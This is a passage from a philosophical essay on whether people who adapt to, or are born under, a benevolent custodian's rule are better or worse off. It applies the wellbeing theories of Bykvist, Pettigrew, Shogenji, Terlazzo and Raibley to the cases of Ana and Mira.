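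The alternatives have serious problems. If a person's actual preferences decided the matter, the fiddler's life would be better for the philosopher only if he took it up, so he would have to know what he was going to do before he could work out what he should do. If the attitudes from every possible life counted, a life someone loved could lose value because, in a life she never led, she would have hated the idea of it. On Ana's figures, Bykvist's rule favours custody. Bykvist is less troubled than Shogenji about comparing strength of feeling between possible selves, since people already say things like "Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath" and seem to understand one another.

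The rule has a surprising consequence when someone's general outlook changes. In one of Bykvist's cases, a person prefers the first of two lives whichever one she leads, yet the second is better for her under the rule. The same might happen with custody. In her free life, Ana is indifferent to that life and rates it 0, and she rates custody −2 because she thinks she would mildly dislike it. Under custody she sleeps well, feels kindly towards everything, and rates custody 6 and her old free life 8. She would prefer freedom whichever life she led. But she would rate her free life 0 while living it and custody 6 while living it, so custody is better for her under the rule.

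A case about food in Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) makes this easier to believe. One pill makes a diner love lemon sorbet, though she loves chocolate ice cream even more. Another makes her hate both, but chocolate slightly less. If she can have the first pill with sorbet or the second with chocolate, she should obviously take the first, although she will prefer chocolate either way. But a custodian could use the same reasoning to defend making people easier to please. Bykvist assumes that people's attitudes are rational, autonomous and authentic, which rules out drugs. It is less clear how to rule out the good humour that comes from years of comfort. A theory based on particular values can do better, because feeling kindly towards everything does not give Ana a say in her town.

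Bykvist's argument also shows only a limited amount about Ana. For simplicity, Bykvist assumes that a person has the same attitudes throughout the life she leads, and defers the question of conflicts over time. Ana held her old values for years in the same life in which the custodian arrived, so they are not the values of a merely possible self. One can therefore agree with Bykvist about the fiddler and still think that what Ana wanted at 45 has some bearing on how her life goes as a whole.

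Pettigrew gives earlier and later selves a say, though in answer to a question about what it is rational to choose rather than about wellbeing. A person is in some ways like a group whose members are her selves at different times, and the self who has to decide should act on a weighted average of their values:

*value of an option = the sum, over all her selves, of weight × how much that self values it*

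Suppose Ana can refuse custody at 45, and only two selves matter, her present self and her self at 55. If she refuses, her values stay the same and both selves score her life at 5.3. If she accepts, her present self scores it at 1.8 and her later self at 8.0. With equal weights, accepting averages 4.9, so she should refuse. She should accept only if she gives her present self less than about 44 per cent of the weight.

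A custodian might try to win Ana's acceptance by making later Ana even happier with her situation. If it raised later Ana's score to a perfect 10, custody would average 5.9 on equal weights, and Ana should accept. But Pettigrew argues that someone can reasonably give less weight to future selves whose values are further from her own, so later Ana's score can count for less as she becomes more devoted to custody. If it counted for 40 per cent, a perfect 10 would bring the average to only 5.1. Pettigrew does not claim that rationality requires these weights, and finds very few absolute rules for setting them. Ana would not be making a mistake if she cared as much about her future selves as her present one.

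This approach also shows why Ana's being glad of custody afterwards is not a good argument for it. By her new values, custody beats her old life by 8.0 to 3.5, but Pettigrew argues that this is the wrong comparison. Suppose a reader can choose a bleak novel or a cheerful one, and will get so caught up in either that she is glad she chose it. The bleak one will leave her miserable, but she will think the cheerful one would have been even worse. The cheerful one will delight her, so she has reason to choose it, although she would be glad of either. Similarly, the Ana who dropped two values and added none would be glad of custody, by 4.8 to 3.5, even though her old life scored 5.3 by her old values.

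Later approval of an influence is also weak evidence when that influence has changed the person. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a reluctant man into adopting a child. He comes to love the child so much that he is grateful when he learns what the government did. Some defenders of such influence would accept it if the people affected approve of it, but Pettigrew has looked for a better test.

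The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo holds that both perspectives can be right. An adapted preference can be good for the later self, since by then its object may suit her better than anything else would. It can still be objectionable beforehand, because the earlier self might have done better to change in a different way. So it is useful to compare custody with Ana's old life, and also to compare this way of changing with others.

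For example, the custodian could have made Ana's teaching unnecessary but left the council some real power. Ana might then have taken up gardening and kept her interest in the town, realising it to a degree of 0.6. That life scores 7.6 by the values she would have come to hold, slightly less than the 8.0 of full adaptation. By the values she held at 45, it scores 5.0, while custody scores 1.8. Ana at 45 would have had good reason to object to the way she changed, although she has no complaint at 55.

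Terlazzo's position fits Ana's case better than one that makes a single self the judge, but it doesn't settle how good her life is overall. Someone who wants one answer still has to weigh her complaint at 45 against her satisfaction at 55. Pettigrew uses weights to address this problem but doesn't fix how large they should be.

### What Ana may still have lost

Even if Ana's present life is better than her old one, she may have lost something in the change. One possible loss is that what she was trying to do before has failed. At 45 she had plans for her pupils and the town that would have taken another fifteen years.

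Shogenji's theory counts this loss only while she minds it. Because people can anticipate the future, news of the coming custody would have made her life go worse as soon as she heard it. Ten years later, remembering her unfinished plans does not harm her, because she no longer values completing them. Nothing in the present can change how well her life went at the time.

Pettigrew has a wider idea of benefit, on which we can benefit even the dead by bringing about what they consistently valued. For example, a grandmother gives up painting and country walks to educate her granddaughter Roshni. She hopes Roshni will go to university, but never says so. Roshni benefits her grandmother by going, even after her grandmother has died. If the same is true of past selves, what happens to the town could be good or bad for Ana's 45-year-old self long after Ana has stopped caring about it.

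This idea needs limits, because people abandon plans all the time. Parfit wanted above all to be a poet when he was young but later lost the desire, and few would think he owed it to his younger self to write poems. Pettigrew thinks that past selves have a stronger claim if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician, gave up time with her friends to practise and study. She has now lost interest in music, but her studying has won her a place to read physics, so she ought to give some weight to what she used to want. Giving something up in expectation of a return doesn't strengthen the claim, however, because that is an investment rather than a real sacrifice.

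If the custodian reopened the council after ten years and offered Ana a seat, she might owe something to her earlier self, who sat through all those meetings, even if she would now rather play chess. But that depends on whether she still benefits from the meetings, and it concerns what she owes, not how well off she is. On her wellbeing, it seems best to say that the failure of her plans was bad for her when she cared about them, and to leave open whether it is still bad for anyone.

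The loss during the years of transition is more definite. If Ana's score rises steadily from 1.8 to 8.0 over ten years, she gets 49 points in that time, while her old life would have given her 53. She makes up the difference about a year and a half later. If she holds on to her old values for the whole ten years and then changes all at once, she gets only 18 points and does not catch up until 13 years later, at 68. Someone who was 70 when the custodian arrived might never catch up. If Ana drops two values and adds none, she falls further behind every year.

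Shogenji leaves the transition out of the main argument by assuming that only the stable period afterwards matters, and doubts that anyone can add up wellbeing across a life in which the standards change. One alternative is to choose the life whose worst period is least bad. Under that rule, Ana would refuse custody, because she would have to go through a period at 1.8 to reach 8.0. People would also refuse most difficult changes that they later find worthwhile, such as emigrating or training as a surgeon.

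The transition would be shorter if people held their values more loosely, and Shogenji recommends this for anyone facing an uncertain future. It resembles the Buddhist ideal of non-attachment, understood as doing one's best to reach a goal but being able to drop it once it is clearly out of reach. This is sensible advice for someone who may fall ill or lose her job, but more worrying as a policy for a custodian, which could save itself trouble by raising people who give up their goals easily. Tiberius's theory suggests a limit to how loosely someone can hold a value, since a person who could give up her daughter as readily as a hobby would hardly value her at all.

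Ana's new values might also be shallower than her old ones, and totals can fail to reflect this. After dropping teaching and the town, she needs only half a point more to overtake her old score. Two hobbies with a combined importance of little more than 0.6, each realised to a degree of 0.8, would be enough. A mild interest in gardening and chess could therefore outweigh the loss of a career and a public life, which seems wrong to many people. Using proportions instead of totals does not help, because they would show an even larger improvement.

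On Raibley's later theory, the model agent has a rich set of values, so Ana moves away from the model if she replaces two central concerns with two pastimes. How far she moves depends on how much the pastimes come to involve. A serious chess player studies for years, forms friendships and rivalries, and can care about the game as much as Ana cared about the council. If her new values have grown that deep, it is hard to find a loss in this respect unless politics is a better thing to care about than chess. An objective list theorist can hold that view, but somebody who starts from Ana's own values cannot.

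Finally, Ana could lose some of her ability to form new values. People often come to care about something because they need to deal with it. She may have first gone to a council meeting because her street had flooded and nobody had cleared the drains. Under a competent custodian the drains are always clear, so she has fewer chances to find things to care about. She took up gardening and chess in her first ten years of custody, so she could still find new interests then. But if they stopped satisfying her at 70, she might have more trouble finding others.

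On Shogenji's theory, losing the ability to go on forming and realising values matters only as a risk, which a custodian would remove by keeping Ana supplied with satisfying hobbies. On Raibley's later theory, that ability is part of wellbeing, so losing it is bad for her even if she never needs it again. Of the remaining losses, this one depends least on what Ana used to want. She could also easily fail to notice it, because she would not miss interests she never developed.

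### People born under custody

Mira, who is 20 and has never known anything else, did not give up any plans or go through a painful transition. She has no past self with different values, so Terlazzo's objection cannot be made on her behalf and there is no such self to include in Pettigrew's averages. If she has been harmed, the harm must be the absence of something she has never had or wanted.

Bykvist remarks that "the absence of a good does not make a bad", meaning that a life someone loves does not become bad because it leaves out other lives she would also have liked. A contented musician goes without the pleasures of being a sailor, but that does not make her life bad. Likewise, if Mira loves her life, having no say in the town does not make it a bad one. Bykvist's argument fits Mira better than Ana, because Mira's attitudes really may stay the same throughout her life.

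A life can contain nothing bad and still be less good than another. A child whose parents never let her hear music will not suffer from wanting it, but she may miss a great pleasure. Shogenji notes that people can enjoy a new food they had no desire for before tasting it. So Mira might benefit from having a say even though she does not want one. To find out, one has to compare W(custody | custody) with W(self-government | self-government), where the second term uses the values she would have had if she had grown up with a vote and a council to argue with.

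Nobody knows what those values would have been. If Mira scores 8.0 now, she might have scored 9 as a passionate councillor, or 5.3 as an overworked teacher who occasionally got her way. Her actual life and the alternative might also share too few values to be ranked. The comparison is less uncertain if custody gave her so little to do or decide that she never learned to care deeply about anything. She would then be far from Raibley's model agent and worse off than almost any alternative would have left her. But if she has close friends, hard-won skills and strong interests, value fulfilment and agency theories both give little reason to pity her.

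After several generations, even this comparison may become impossible. Custody would affect who met whom and when they had children, so most of the people born under it would never have existed without it. Pettigrew discusses Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child she conceived now a high risk of cancer around the age of forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone, but she will have a different child. Waiting seems clearly right, but the child she would have now could not complain that waiting would have made him healthier, since he would not have been born. Similarly, someone whose grandparents met because of the custodian cannot say that she would have been better off if it had never arrived.

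Mira might still be better off if the custodian changed its terms now. This compares two futures for a person who already exists, and it does not depend on what would have happened to her grandparents. Some of her generation would probably come to love public life if they could take part in it, and would do better by their new values than they do by their present ones. Others would try it once and go back to their gardens. The first group is worse off for having no say, although none of them feels it. Neither they nor the custodian could tell who belonged to that group without giving people a chance to try.
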